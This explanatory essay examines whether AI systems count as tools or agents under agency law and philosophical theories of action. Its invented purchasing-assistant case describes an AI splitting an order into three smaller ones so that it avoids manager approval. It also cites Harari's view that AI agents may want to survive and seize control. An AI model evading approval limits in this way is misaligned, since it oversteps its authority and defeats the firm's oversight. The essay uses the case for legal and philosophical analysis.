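# Tool or Agent: How Law and Philosophy Classify AI Systems Whose Behaviour Takes Shape in Use

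## What "tool" and "agent" mean, and what depends on the difference

Law and philosophy both distinguish tools, which someone uses, from agents, which act. A tool, or instrument, is a thing whose effects are attributed to whoever uses, supplies or controls it. For example, any credit or blame for a photograph goes to the photographer, not the camera. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2025) notes that courts and copyright offices have traditionally treated cameras and word processors this way.

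Artificial intelligence has made the division harder to apply. Companies now sell "AI agents", software that receives a goal, works out the steps and carries them out. The developers do not write those steps, and the users often do not know them in advance. When such a system makes a bad purchase or a false statement, the law has to attribute it to somebody, and so far it has mostly done so by treating the software as a tool. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether that still works, partly because they disagree about the systems and partly because the word "agent" has three meanings.

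### Three meanings of "agent"

In philosophy, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*. Acting usually means doing something intentionally and for a reason, so anyone who goes out to buy milk is an agent. Some philosophers also accept "minimal" kinds of agency that require much less.

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of someone else. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an authoritative summary of the American rules, defines agency as a relationship between two persons, in which the principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The agent also owes the principal loyalty. A lawyer is the agent of a client, and an employee who buys stock for a shop is the agent of the shop. DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles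 in Agency Law* describes such an agent as an extension of the principal's legal personality in dealings with outsiders. A legal agent is therefore close to a tool, because in both cases the consequences fall on another person, but a legal agent also has duties and can break them.

Computer scientists use "agent" in yet another sense. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) quotes the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which says computer agents are expected to operate autonomously, perceive their environment, persist over time, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, from the intergovernmental OECD, similarly defines AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, while "agentic AI" generally refers to several such agents working together.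 Neither definition requires an agent to be loyal to a principal or to have reasons in the philosopher's sense. Official definitions also vary. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares those from bodies that include the OECD, the American standards agency NIST, the UK's data protection regulator and the governments of Singapore and New Zealand.

A thing can be an agent in one of these senses but not in another. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), which DeMott discusses, the sponsors of a successful California ballot initiative wanted to defend it in federal court after state officials declined to. They had planned a campaign and were running a lawsuit, so they were agents by philosophers' standards. But the US Supreme Court held that they were not agents of the state, because they owed it no fiduciary duties (duties of loyalty) and were not under its control.

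Conversely, when a collector consigns a painting to an auction house for sale, the house becomes the collector's legal agent. The house is usually a company, and one can doubt whether a company, as distinct from its staff, has any intentions of its own, but the law of agency applies whether or not it does.

A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts up when dust gathers is an agent in the technical sense. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) are willing to call it an agent in the philosophical sense too, on a par with a sponge larva that swims towards light. They treat agency as a bundle of seven capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy, which a system can have in varying degrees. Stricter philosophical accounts would exclude the vacuum cleaner because it has no reasons for what it does, and in law it is not anyone's agent.

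On the prevailing view, an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The official commentary to the Restatement describes a computer program as "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". Noam Kolt, who quotes the line in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), calls this the apparent consensus and cites scholars on both sides. One would treat a computer as a human agent wherever a principal uses it like one. Another replies that the resulting relationship would be unrecognizable as agency. Kolt suggests a middle position, that the case for applying agency law gets stronger as the system becomes more autonomous.

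The Restatement's definition supports the consensus, because it requires two persons and the consent of both. But *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds a real overlap between the legal and computing uses of the word, since lawyers and computer scientists both study what an agent should do when its instructions leave something out. Computer science has mostly neglected loyalty and the position of third parties who deal with the agent. Desai and Riedl therefore resist what they describe as a call in recent legal discussion to give "agent" its legal meaning when it refers to software. They use agency law to identify harms that engineers should prevent, and do not propose applying its rules to programs as if they were employees.

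### How an AI agent works

A present-day AI agent is built around a trained model, usually a large language model, which is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Its behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules that someone wrote, and the same request can produce different answers. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, contrasts this with older rule-based programs, whose developers supplied the rules and which gave the same output for the same input.

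By itself a model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers surround it with ordinary software that does four things:

- It supplies instructions, a text that states the goal and any limits.
- It connects the model to other programs, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment system. (Engineers call these programs the agent's "tools", which is unfortunate in this context.)
- It keeps a memory, meaning stored notes and records that it feeds back to the model when they are needed.
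- It runs a loop. The software gives the model the instructions and a record of everything so far, and the model generates a next step, for example a request to search for flights. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and runs the model again, until the model's output marks the task as finished or some limit stops it.

The Law Commission gives the example of a person who directs an AI agent to plan and book a holiday. The system breaks the goal into steps (choose a place, search for accommodation, stay within a budget) and then makes the bookings through a web browser. Chai and Railton say that in most current systems, humans likewise set the end goal and the system forms the sub-goals and plans.

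Because each result feeds into the next step, small early differences can grow. Mukherjee and Chang imagine two researchers who ask OpenAI's DeepResearch, an agent that writes research reports, the same question about climate policy. One report relies on econometrics because the system found economics journals, while the other focuses on political feasibility because the system found policy journals.

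An AI system may involve several parties, including a developer, who builds the model or system, and a deployer, who puts it to use for some purpose. The deployment context is everything outside the trained model that shapes what it does in use, including its instructions, permissions, memory and any other agents it deals with. Runtime-emergent behaviour is conduct that neither the developer nor the user specified, and that arises from the model and its deployment context together while the system runs.

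### An invented example: the purchasing assistant

In this invented case, a firm builds a purchasing assistant on a language model that it buys from a developer. The assistant can read the stock records, write to suppliers, accept their terms and place orders. Its instructions are to keep stock up at the lowest cost. The firm's ordering system holds any order above £10,000 until a manager approves it.

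In its second month, the assistant finds a supplier that offers a discount on twelve-month supply contracts, and signs one. Later the firm needs £27,000 worth of goods quickly, but according to the records, approvals tend to take several days. The assistant places three orders of £9,000 each, and no manager sees any of them. Nobody at the firm or the developer had told it to sign long contracts or split orders, or told it not to. Then market prices fall, and the firm wants to get out of the contract.

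### What turns on the label

The law can impose duties only on legal persons, meaning anything the law lets hold rights and duties in its own name. Companies and human beings are legal persons, but AI systems are not. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, starts from this point in a draft on harm caused by AI. According to the summary of the draft in *UKJT consultation*, by the law firm CMS, AI has no legal personality, so no one can hold the system itself legally responsible. Attribution is therefore needed, which is the legal step of treating an act, a statement or a state of mind as belonging to a particular person.

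The first question is who is bound by the twelve-month contract. If the assistant is a tool, the firm signed using a machine, as it might have used a pen. If a human buyer had signed, a court would ask whether the buyer had authority. Under the Restatement, a buyer has actual authority if the buyer reasonably believes that the firm wants the deal, and apparent authority if the supplier reasonably believes, because of something the firm said or did, that the buyer may make it. Either kind can bind the firm, but only actual authority depends on the buyer's beliefs, and it is far from clear that a purchasing assistant has any.

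Who pays for harm depends on which kind of liability applies. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care towards someone to whom one owes it. It usually involves foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person would have anticipated a harm of that kind. Strict liability does not require fault. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong, typically an employer for an employee's. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce's position is that those who develop, deploy or operate AI are in most cases liable only if they were negligent. The main exception is that a producer is strictly liable for physical harm from a defective product, though it remains unclear how that rule applies to software. An employer can also be vicariously liable when an employee uses AI carelessly.

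Classifying an AI system as a tool can make it harder for the person it harms to get compensation. If a human buyer injures an outsider through carelessness at work, the employer pays even if it was not at fault itself. If the purchasing assistant does the same thing, there is no careless employee, so the outsider has to show that the firm or the developer was careless. That is difficult if neither of them specified the behaviour or had reason to expect it. In the worst case, no natural or legal person is liable for what an AI system did, which the Law Commission, quoted by the law firm Wiggin, calls a "liability gap". The law leaves many accidental losses with the people who suffer them, so such a gap is not necessarily a defect. It becomes one if firms can avoid paying for certain harms just by replacing an employee with software.

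Guilt is harder to transfer than a debt, because many offences require intention or knowledge. A human buyer who split an order to get around the approval limit would have broken an agent's duty to stay within the authority the firm gave, and might have committed fraud, depending on the facts. The assistant placed the same three orders, but no human intended to evade anything. Making the assistant a legal person would not solve this alone. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*, the Law Commission noted that there would also have to be some way to punish it.

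### Harari and Margaryan

In the best-known public exchange on the question, which has little to do with contracts or damages, the historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued for several years that AI is an agent. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about the book *Nexus*, Harari contrasts AI with the printing press and the atom bomb because people decided what to print and which cities to bomb, whereas AI begins to make such decisions itself. At Davos in January 2026, Harari compared AI to a knife that decides whether to cut salad or kill someone, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

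Harari made an earlier version of the claim on *The Daily Show*. Margaryan (2025) calls it erroneous in *AI is not an agent*, written for the Oxford Internet Institute. Margaryan argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on it, and that machines cannot currently do these things. On this view, AI is an advanced tool and should stay one, with a human "at the helm" who uses it for human purposes. Margaryan also objects to calling AI a "collaborator", because this presents the operation of an algorithm as agency.

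Much of this disagreement is about the word "agent". Harari's main point is that these systems select actions that no person selected, which is roughly the technical sense of the word and is true of the purchasing assistant. Margaryan denies that they are agents in a demanding philosophical sense, which is compatible with Harari's point. Harari even told the Davos audience that AIs are "obviously not persons" and have neither body nor mind. A separate legal question raised there was whether states should recognise AIs as legal persons, as some already recognise companies, rivers and gods. Harari's reason for treating AI differently from a river is again that humans make the river's decisions for it.

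Neither writer keeps to one meaning throughout. In the same session, Harari said that AI agents can acquire a will to survive, and likened them to hired mercenaries who have minds of their own and may seize the country. A system that chooses its own steps towards someone else's goal need not have a will to survive or a mind of its own, so this part of the argument requires the philosophical sense of "agent" and evidence that AI systems fit it. Margaryan moves from what AI is to what it ought to be. The claim that people should remain in control is a reason to design systems in a certain way, but it does not show that the firm was in control when the three orders went out.

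Neither Harari nor Margaryan uses "agent" in the legal sense, which doesn't fit their dispute well. Harari's agent is dangerous because it may escape control, while a legal agent is by definition under someone's control. Margaryan's human at the helm, who sets the purposes and directs the work, could be a person using a tool or a principal directing an agent. Once these meanings are separated, Harari and Margaryan still disagree about whether anything in these systems amounts to intention.

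## What philosophers require of something that acts

Philosophers disagree about whether a thing must have intentions to act, and about what it takes to have one. The lecture notes *Mind and Reality* quote Harry Frankfurt's statement of the underlying problem, which is to explain the contrast between what an agent does and "what merely happens to him". A man who trips over a rug and a man who pretends to trip may move in exactly the same way, yet only the pretender does it on purpose. Some philosophers explain the difference by the pretender's reasons, some by his control over the movement, and some by how well an observer can predict him by supposing that he wants something. These accounts mostly give the same answers about people but different answers about animals, companies and machines.

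### Acting for a reason

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined an action as intentional if it makes sense to ask the person "Why are you doing that?" as a request for their reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach "strikingly social". The question does not apply if the person did not know they were doing the action, or if the movement was involuntary, like the jerk of a body falling asleep. It still applies if the answer is "For no particular reason", though Anscombe thought there would be no intentional action at all if nobody ever had a better answer.

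Anscombe also held that one action has many descriptions, and that a person may do it intentionally under some but not others. In her central example, a man moves his arm up and down, which works a pump, which fills a house's tank with poisoned water, which poisons the people inside. If he wants them dead, he does all of this intentionally, and each description gives the intention behind the one before. If he knows about the poison but says he was only doing his job, he has given no reason for poisoning anyone. Anscombe then had to ask whether people can settle what they intend just by saying so.

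People normally know what they are doing without having to watch themselves do it. Anscombe compared this knowledge to a shopping list. If a shopper's basket does not match his list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if it does not match the notes of a detective following him, the mistake is in the notes.

Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, whose earliest paper dates from 1963, accepted the point about descriptions but argued, against Anscombe and others, that reasons are causes. On his account, someone who acts for a reason has a "primary reason", which consists of a favourable attitude, such as a desire or a sense of duty, towards actions with a certain property, and a belief that this action, under some description, has that property. The primary reason must cause the action, because people can have a reason without acting on it. A man may want to lose weight and believe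 that exercise would help, yet exercise only because his friends do.

Davidson derived a general test for agency from this. Under the test, a person is the agent of an event if what he did was intentional under at least one description. Suppose someone spills coffee. If he meant to spill it, he acted intentionally. If he meant to spill the cup's contents but thought they were tea, he did not spill the coffee intentionally, but spilling it is still his action because he meant to spill what was in the cup. If somebody jogged his hand, the spill is not his action.

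In their accounts, neither Anscombe nor Davidson mentions what an agent is made of. Davidson thought that the basic human actions are bodily movements, but he stretched "movement" to cover deciding and computing, so the lack of a body may not rule a machine out. A machine would need reasons, though. For Anscombe, this means that one can question its conduct in the right way, and for Davidson, that it has attitudes and beliefs that cause what it does.

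### Where tools fit

This theory accounts for tools through what the philosopher Joel Feinberg called the accordion effect. A man moves his finger, flips a switch, lights up a room and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar to his presence. We can say he did any of these things. Feinberg wrote as if the action itself stretched to include its consequences, but Davidson replied that only the description stretches. When a queen pours poison into a king's ear, she needs to do nothing more to kill him, so the pouring and the killing are one action, which we can describe with or without its result.

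According to Davidson, only an agent's actions can be redescribed in terms of their effects, which he calls the accordion effect. If Jones swings a bat, hits a ball and the ball goes through a window, then Jones broke the window. We do not say that the bat broke it, and when we say that the ball did, we mean only that the ball's motion caused the breakage. A tool therefore adds no action of its own. Its effects provide new descriptions of what its user did, including descriptions the user would not recognize. Davidson imagines a naval officer who presses a button to order tea and instead fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer sank the ship, though he did not intend to. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the sinking would not have been his action, because he would have done nothing intentionally.

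*Agents and their actions* denies that actions are events and holds that there are inanimate agents. But if a falling rock can be an agent, calling something an agent does not help decide whether anyone should answer for what it does.

The accordion effect works less well when a second person's act comes between the first person's act and the result. Davidson admits in a footnote that if Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford deliberately, we certainly do not conclude that Jones shot Clifford, and we may hesitate to say that Jones killed him. This is the philosophical root of the difference between a tool and an agent. If the purchasing assistant is like a bat, the employee who switched it on used it to sign a twelve-month contract, though unintentionally, much as the officer sank a ship, but if it is like Smith, the employee only caused it to sign one.

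Either way, nobody at the firm split the £27,000 order intentionally, since everyone there could honestly answer "I did not know we were doing that". Anscombe discusses a related case, a man who directs a project without seeing it. He seems to know what is happening on the site because he gave the orders, but it is hard to explain how this is knowledge if the workers do not carry them out. A manager who gives an assistant only a goal has a weaker claim to know what the assistant is doing, because the orders do not mention most of what it will do.

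The accordion effect also has no natural limit. The developer's decision to train the model contributed earlier to the same contract, as did somebody's decision to hire the manager. Davidson's theory can be used to identify whose actions led to an outcome, but not who ought to pay.

### Guidance and self-maintenance

Frankfurt thought that an account of action should not rely on reasons. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), he compared a spider walking along the ground with one whose legs a boy moves in the same pattern by pulling strings tied to them. He argued that the difference between acting and being moved is the same for spiders as for us, so an account of it cannot depend on abilities that spiders lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the spider's walking as low-level activity that has a purpose for the spider, which directly controls its legs.

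For Frankfurt, a movement is purposive if it is guided, meaning that something would correct its course if other forces interfered, even if no correction turns out to be necessary. A driver coasting downhill who is happy with the car's speed and direction is still in control of it. For a purposive movement to be an action, the agent must do the guiding. A person's pupils widen purposively when the light fades, but this is not an action because a mechanism in the eye guides it.

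*Mind and Reality* suggests that those who tie action to intention could reply that spiders may have intentions after all. That reply would save their theory, but only by making intentions much more common.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), try to explain when guidance belongs to the system itself. They set three conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

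- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without an observer who decides where it ends.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of its dealings with the environment.
- Normativity: it regulates those dealings by norms of its own, so that it can fail by its own standard.

They define asymmetry in terms of the ordinary two-way influence between a system's state *S* and its environment's state *E*, which they write as d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*). Both functions depend on background conditions, such as whether there is ground underfoot. An agent can at certain times change one of these conditions, *p*, through its own state: Δ*p* = *H*(*S*). A person diving off a cliff does this with their leg muscles at the moment of the jump. More obvious definitions fail because an agent need not supply the energy for what it does, as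 when a gliding bird lets the wind carry it, and because statistics about what influences what would barely distinguish the diver from someone falling off the cliff for most of the way down.

A kitten that its mother pulls close for warmth is an individual whose needs are being met, but it is not acting, because the mother does the pulling. The tremors of Parkinson's disease originate in the patient but are not actions, because they do not follow any norm. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions, because it continually rebuilds itself and will die if it fails to find food. A robot, by contrast, is usually a single thing only because its parts hold together and its designer finds it useful to treat them as a unit. The designer also sets the standards for its performance. Barandiaran and colleagues take from the philosopher Hans Jonas the idea that an artefact's identity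 is given to it from outside, whereas an organism's identity is its own.

Some philosophers require an agent to be an organized system that regulates its exchanges with its environment and thereby helps to keep itself going, but they do not require it to be alive. A machine could in principle meet this requirement, though very few machines have to act to keep existing.

### Judging a system by what it does

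Daniel Dennett, who set out his theory most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out what the laws of nature will make it do. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as it was built to. From the intentional stance, one treats it as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. On Dennett's view, to be a believer is just to be something whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively. A believer therefore needs neither a special kind of inner reason nor the capacity to maintain itself.

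A chess program is the standard example. A good player can often predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win, while hardly anyone can do so from its circuits or code. The theory does not apply to everything. One could say that a lectern believes it is in the best possible place and wants to stay there, but this predicts nothing we did not already know.

Ned Block's 1981 argument against behavioural tests of intelligence also counts against Dennett. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would be as predictable from the intentional stance as a person, although it only looks up replies. Dennett could answer that nobody could build such a machine, because the table of replies would be too large for the universe. That answer will not satisfy those who think that belief depends on how a system works.

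Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed another test in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). An agent must be interactive (it and its environment affect each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside stimulus) and adaptable (its experience can change the rules by which it changes state). Whether something passes depends on the "level of abstraction", the list of features that the observer is tracking. Their example is a device made of matchboxes and beads that plays noughts and crosses and gains or loses beads after each game. Someone who watches a series of games sees it learn, while someone who also knows the rule for the beads sees it follow a fixed procedure.

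Critics worry about this relativity because whoever picks the level of abstraction seems to pick the answer. Floridi and Sanders reply that the purpose of an inquiry determines which level is appropriate. A supplier who negotiates with the purchasing assistant sees it adjust to earlier messages, while an engineer sees an unchanging model that receives a longer record each time. The supplier's level seems the appropriate one for a dispute over what the supplier could reasonably believe.

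Christian List and Philip Pettit say in *Group Agency* (2011) that an agent has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the ability to act on both to change its environment. A simple robot that stands fallen cylinders upright would qualify. Groups such as companies, courts and governments, the book's subject, can also qualify, and a group's views need not be those of its members.

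Suppose three directors agree to sign a contract if, and only if, the supplier is reliable and the price is good. One thinks both are true, one thinks the supplier is reliable but expensive, and one thinks it is cheap but unreliable. Most of them think the supplier is reliable and most think the price is good, but most are against signing. To be consistent, the board has to adopt a position that most of its members reject. List and Pettit conclude that a group which keeps its judgements consistent over time is an agent in its own right, and that calling it one is not merely a way of talking about its members.

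Chai and Railton list seven capacities that come in degrees, so they set no single threshold for agency. The capacities are autonomy, planning, learning, representing the environment, pursuing goals, assigning expected values to possible actions and choosing between those actions. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these, while a person has all seven and others, such as self-reflection.

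### Five cases

The table applies these accounts to an ordinary thermostat, a conventional chess program, a dog, a company and the purchasing assistant. The philosophers discuss only some of these cases, so several entries are inferred from their conditions.

| Account | Thermostat | Chess program | Dog | Company | Purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anscombe | No | No | Yes | Through its people | Disputed |
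| Davidson | No | No | No | Through its people | Disputed |
| Frankfurt | Probably not | Doubtful | Yes | Unclear | Disputed |
| Dennett | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Floridi and Sanders | No | Only if it learns | Yes | Yes | Depends on the level |
| List and Pettit | Barely | Yes, within chess | Yes | Yes, if well organized | Yes |
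| Chai and Railton | Barely | Yes, narrowly | Yes | Yes | Yes, with goals set by others |

Davidson argued in later papers that a creature without language, such as a dog, cannot have beliefs, because believing something requires grasping that one could be wrong, and this requires communication with others. Most people would sooner reject the argument than deny that dogs have beliefs. Anscombe, by contrast, was willing to attribute intentions to animals, and to say that a cat crouches in order to stalk a bird. Language is the one thing on Davidson's list that the assistant handles well. But Davidson also thought that words get their meaning partly from a speaker's dealings with objects that other speakers can perceive too, and it is unclear how far a model trained on text has had such dealings.

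A company has no body, so on Davidson's account it can act only when its employees do. This leaves out cases like that of the three directors, where the board holds a view that most of its members reject. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk argues that theories based on intention cannot show that a group is an autonomous agent, but that the conditions from *Defining Agency* can. A company partly meets those conditions, since it decides who belongs to it and fails if it cannot pay its bills. But its boundaries also depend on company law and the people who apply it, so Jonas would regard its identity as borrowed.

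By Frankfurt's test, the purchasing assistant's behaviour was purposive, because the assistant found a way round the approval step when it got in the way of buying the goods quickly. It is much less clear whether the assistant guided the process as a person guides a car or as a mechanism in the eye guides the pupil. Frankfurt's distinction depends on telling a person apart from a mechanism inside that person, and software has no obvious equivalent of that boundary.

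*Defining Agency* would not count the firm's purchasing assistant as an agent. If the assistant buys badly, the firm suffers, but the assistant is neither better nor worse off. Engineers also decided what counts as part of it. The answer might change for a system that had to earn the money for its own computing and stopped running if it couldn't.

### The argument that machines cannot act

Deborah Johnson gave a well-known argument against machine agency in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). It begins from the same picture of action as Davidson's. In outline:

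1. Behaviour is action, of the kind that morality can judge, only if the agent's own mental states cause it, including an intending to act.
2. Computer systems do not have mental states.
3. Even if some of their internal states counted as mental, none would be an intending to act, because intending requires a freedom that computers lack.
4. So computer systems are not moral agents.

Johnson does not regard computers as neutral objects, because designers build purposes into them and users add their own. What a computer does therefore reflects the intentions of both. Johnson calls a computer a "moral entity", meaning that it belongs in a moral assessment, but always together with its designers and users.

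Floridi and Sanders reject the first premise. They count a system as a moral agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and can cause good or harm, whatever goes on inside it. They also distinguish being the source of a harm from being to blame for it, so they can call a program the source without blaming it. Johnson's defenders can fairly reply that this changes the subject, because people cared about moral agency as a basis for blame.

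Functionalists dispute the second premise. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right role. A belief, for example, is a state that perceptions tend to produce and that combines with desires to produce behaviour, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. If so, nobody can rule out mental states in computers without examining each system. According to a summary of the disagreement by Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe, quoted in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* (Waltermann, 2021), defenders of the standard view treat the behaviour that is enough for functionalists as only an indication of the capacities that matter. Those capacities usually include consciousness, and some philosophers, such as Kenneth Himma, think the idea of an agent presupposes it.

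The third premise is harder to refute. One reply is that human ends also come from elsewhere, such as evolution, parents and employers, and a buyer who spends all day pursuing the firm's goals still acts. But the buyer can question those goals or resign, and has other things to care about. Chai and Railton accept that people supply the final goal in most present systems, but point out that the concept of agency does not require this. If Johnson's premise is only about where goals come from, it may fail for future systems, and it would also imply that employees pursuing a firm's goals do not act. The premise is stronger if it is about whether anything matters to the system. *Defining Agency* gives a way to make that precise without mentioning consciousness or free will, because a thing that must act to survive has something at stake.

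Chai and Railton think the stakes can be something other than survival. They argue that an AI agent can suffer setbacks in pursuing its goals, so restricting its resources could work as a penalty. Training and feedback do change what such systems do, and a penalty could work in that sense. But it does not follow that the penalty is bad for the system, any more than correcting a thermostat is bad for the thermostat.

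### Beliefs, goals and selves in language models

Johnson wrote before today's large language models existed, and these models make the second premise harder to assume. An agent built on one can produce a plan, give reasons for it and revise it when something goes wrong. Chai and Railton describe a user asking an agent to buy a cinema ticket. Without further prompting, the agent might check the listings and reviews, consider which films the user has liked before, and pay. A natural explanation is that the agent believed the film would suit the user. Dennett would accept this explanation as literally true. For Davidson, it would be true only if such a belief helped to cause the purchase. The agent's own account of its reasons does not establish that, because the model may generate a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it made the choice.

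The evidence on whether language models have goals is mixed. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They found that a single scale of preferences accounted for the answers to a considerable degree, and that the fit was better for more capable models. This is some evidence of the stable attitudes that Davidson's theory needs. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reached a more sceptical result in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), a study of the cultural values that models express. They found that changing the format of a question altered the answers enough to undermine conclusions about what a model values. The two results are compatible, since a model may answer consistently within one format and differently in another. But any claim about what the purchasing assistant prefers would have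 to specify the setting.

It is also hard to say what has the beliefs and goals. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers describes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", states that a system has if its behaviour supports interpreting it that way, whether or not it has a mind. These could belong to the trained model, a copy running on particular hardware, or something that lasts only as long as one conversation. The model is a poor candidate because it may be arguing opposite sides for two users at once, and Chalmers prefers candidates tied to a particular conversation.

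The purchasing assistant's goal of keeping costs low is in its instructions, and the model behind it serves other firms with other goals. Its knowledge of approval times is in the stored records. The firm could switch to another developer's model overnight and keep the instructions and the records. If anything wants cheap supplies, it is the whole arrangement of model, instructions and records, much of which the firm put together itself.

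Chai and Railton say that chatbots lack a unified self, consciousness and emotion, and that a chatbot that seems supportive is only shallowly simulating that trait. They see little reason to think existing AI agents have conscious experience. They are more open to a weaker kind of consciousness, in which a system represents its own states and uses that representation to guide its actions, but they consider the unity of any such "self" an unsolved problem.

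They argue that AI agents can count as agents without a unified psyche or moral emotions. A company has neither, yet it can outlive its members, own property that belongs to none of them, and pay fines. In their view, it is enough that a thing can pursue goals, follow or break norms, and respond to incentives. They acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. A company has a name and an entry in a register, whereas an AI agent may run partly on remote servers, involve several other agents and receive constant updates, so it can be hard to say which agent did something.

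### Whether the law needs a "real" agent

Waltermann argues that lawyers need not wait for philosophers to settle these questions. Many objections to holding AI systems legally responsible rest on the same argument, that only something with certain characteristics, such as intentions, free will or consciousness, can be responsible, and that AI systems lack them. Waltermann separates two versions of this argument, one about what the law can do and one about what it should do.

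The law can treat such a system as an agent. Legal rules are human creations, and legislators have given legal status to many kinds of things and withheld it from people who obviously could act. Medieval courts tried animals for crimes. Until 1957, married women in the Netherlands could not perform legal acts without their husbands' consent. The Dutch rule shows that a legal category can depart from the facts about who acts, and that this can be a serious injustice.

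Waltermann therefore spends longer on the claim that the law should recognize only "real" agents. People feel that their conscious intentions cause what they do, but psychologists have found many cases in which this feeling misleads. In one experiment, researchers asked people to choose freely which finger to move, but determined the choice by magnetically stimulating their brains. The participants still reported that they had decided. In another, people judging candidates for police chief favoured the male candidate whether he was the streetwise one or the educated one, and explained their choice by whichever quality he had. Waltermann argues that if human agency is partly a story people tell about themselves, the conviction that humans have it and machines do not is too weak a basis for a legal rule.

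Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than this suggests. Waltermann also cites a study in which reading words about rudeness made people more likely to interrupt a conversation (67%, against 38% in the control group), and another in which judges' parole decisions varied with the time since their last meal. Other researchers have failed to replicate several priming effects like the first, and critics of the parole study attribute at least part of its result to the order of the cases. People who are sometimes wrong about their reasons may also still act for reasons. Davidson's theory allows for such mistakes because it explains an action by what caused it, not by what the person says about it.

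Waltermann concedes that none of these findings proves the ordinary view mistaken, and concludes only that saying an AI system is not really an agent does not settle whether the law should treat it as one. Anyone who opposes treating it as an agent needs a further argument about the consequences. Bartosz Brozek and Marek Jakubiec offer one: they think rules that make machines responsible would be so far from how people understand responsibility that they would not be put into practice. Waltermann expects the opposite, because people are quick to treat machines as if they had intentions, and because the law itself affects whom people think of as responsible.

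## Formal tests for telling an agent from a device

Computer scientists have tried to turn some of these accounts into calculations and experiments that could be run on a system without first deciding whether it has a mind. Most of these tests start from Dennett's intentional stance, the idea that something is an agent if its goals are a good guide to what it will do. To get a definite answer, researchers have to specify which goals to consider, what the rival explanations are, and where the system ends and its environment begins.

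### Scoring behaviour

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. A device is a system described by a rule that links inputs to outputs, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent is a system described by a goal, and an observer predicts it by working out what would achieve the goal. The observer draws up a family of goals and a family of rules, gives every member a weight, and calculates how probable the observed behaviour is under each family. Call these probabilities *G* for the goals and *D* for the rules. If the observer initially considers the two families equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

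P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

Suppose a warehouse robot makes five moves. (The example is invented.) The observer considers four possible destinations, each with a weight of 1/4, and 100 possible rules, each with a weight of 1/100. One destination fits all five moves, and so does one rule. To allow for mistakes, the observer assumes that the robot follows its goal or its rule 90% of the time, so either explanation gives the five moves a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the other destinations and rules fit badly enough to ignore, then:

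- *G* = 1/4 × 0.59 ≈ 0.148
- *D* = 1/100 × 0.59 ≈ 0.006
- P(agent | behaviour) ≈ 0.148 / (0.148 + 0.006) ≈ 0.96

The goal scores higher because it fits the moves as well as the rule does and was one of fewer candidates. An observer who considered only four rules, one of which fitted, would get 0.5 from the same five moves.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid, with four coloured balloons as its possible goals. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its path was about 900 times more probable under the goals than under the rules. When it ran in circles, the rules explained its path far better. When it moved randomly, the method put the probability that it was a device at 92%, though neither the goals nor the rules explained its movement well. When it headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the rules explained its path better until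 the researchers allowed agents to change goals on the way, which made the goals the better explanation.

A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, heat" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is more clearly an agent. It can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights, the numbers set during training.

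In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfect for reducing the flow of water, so the method may classify it as an agent. They also point out that if a system only ever makes one yes-or-no choice, a description of its goal cannot be shorter than a description of its behaviour.

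### Changing the consequences

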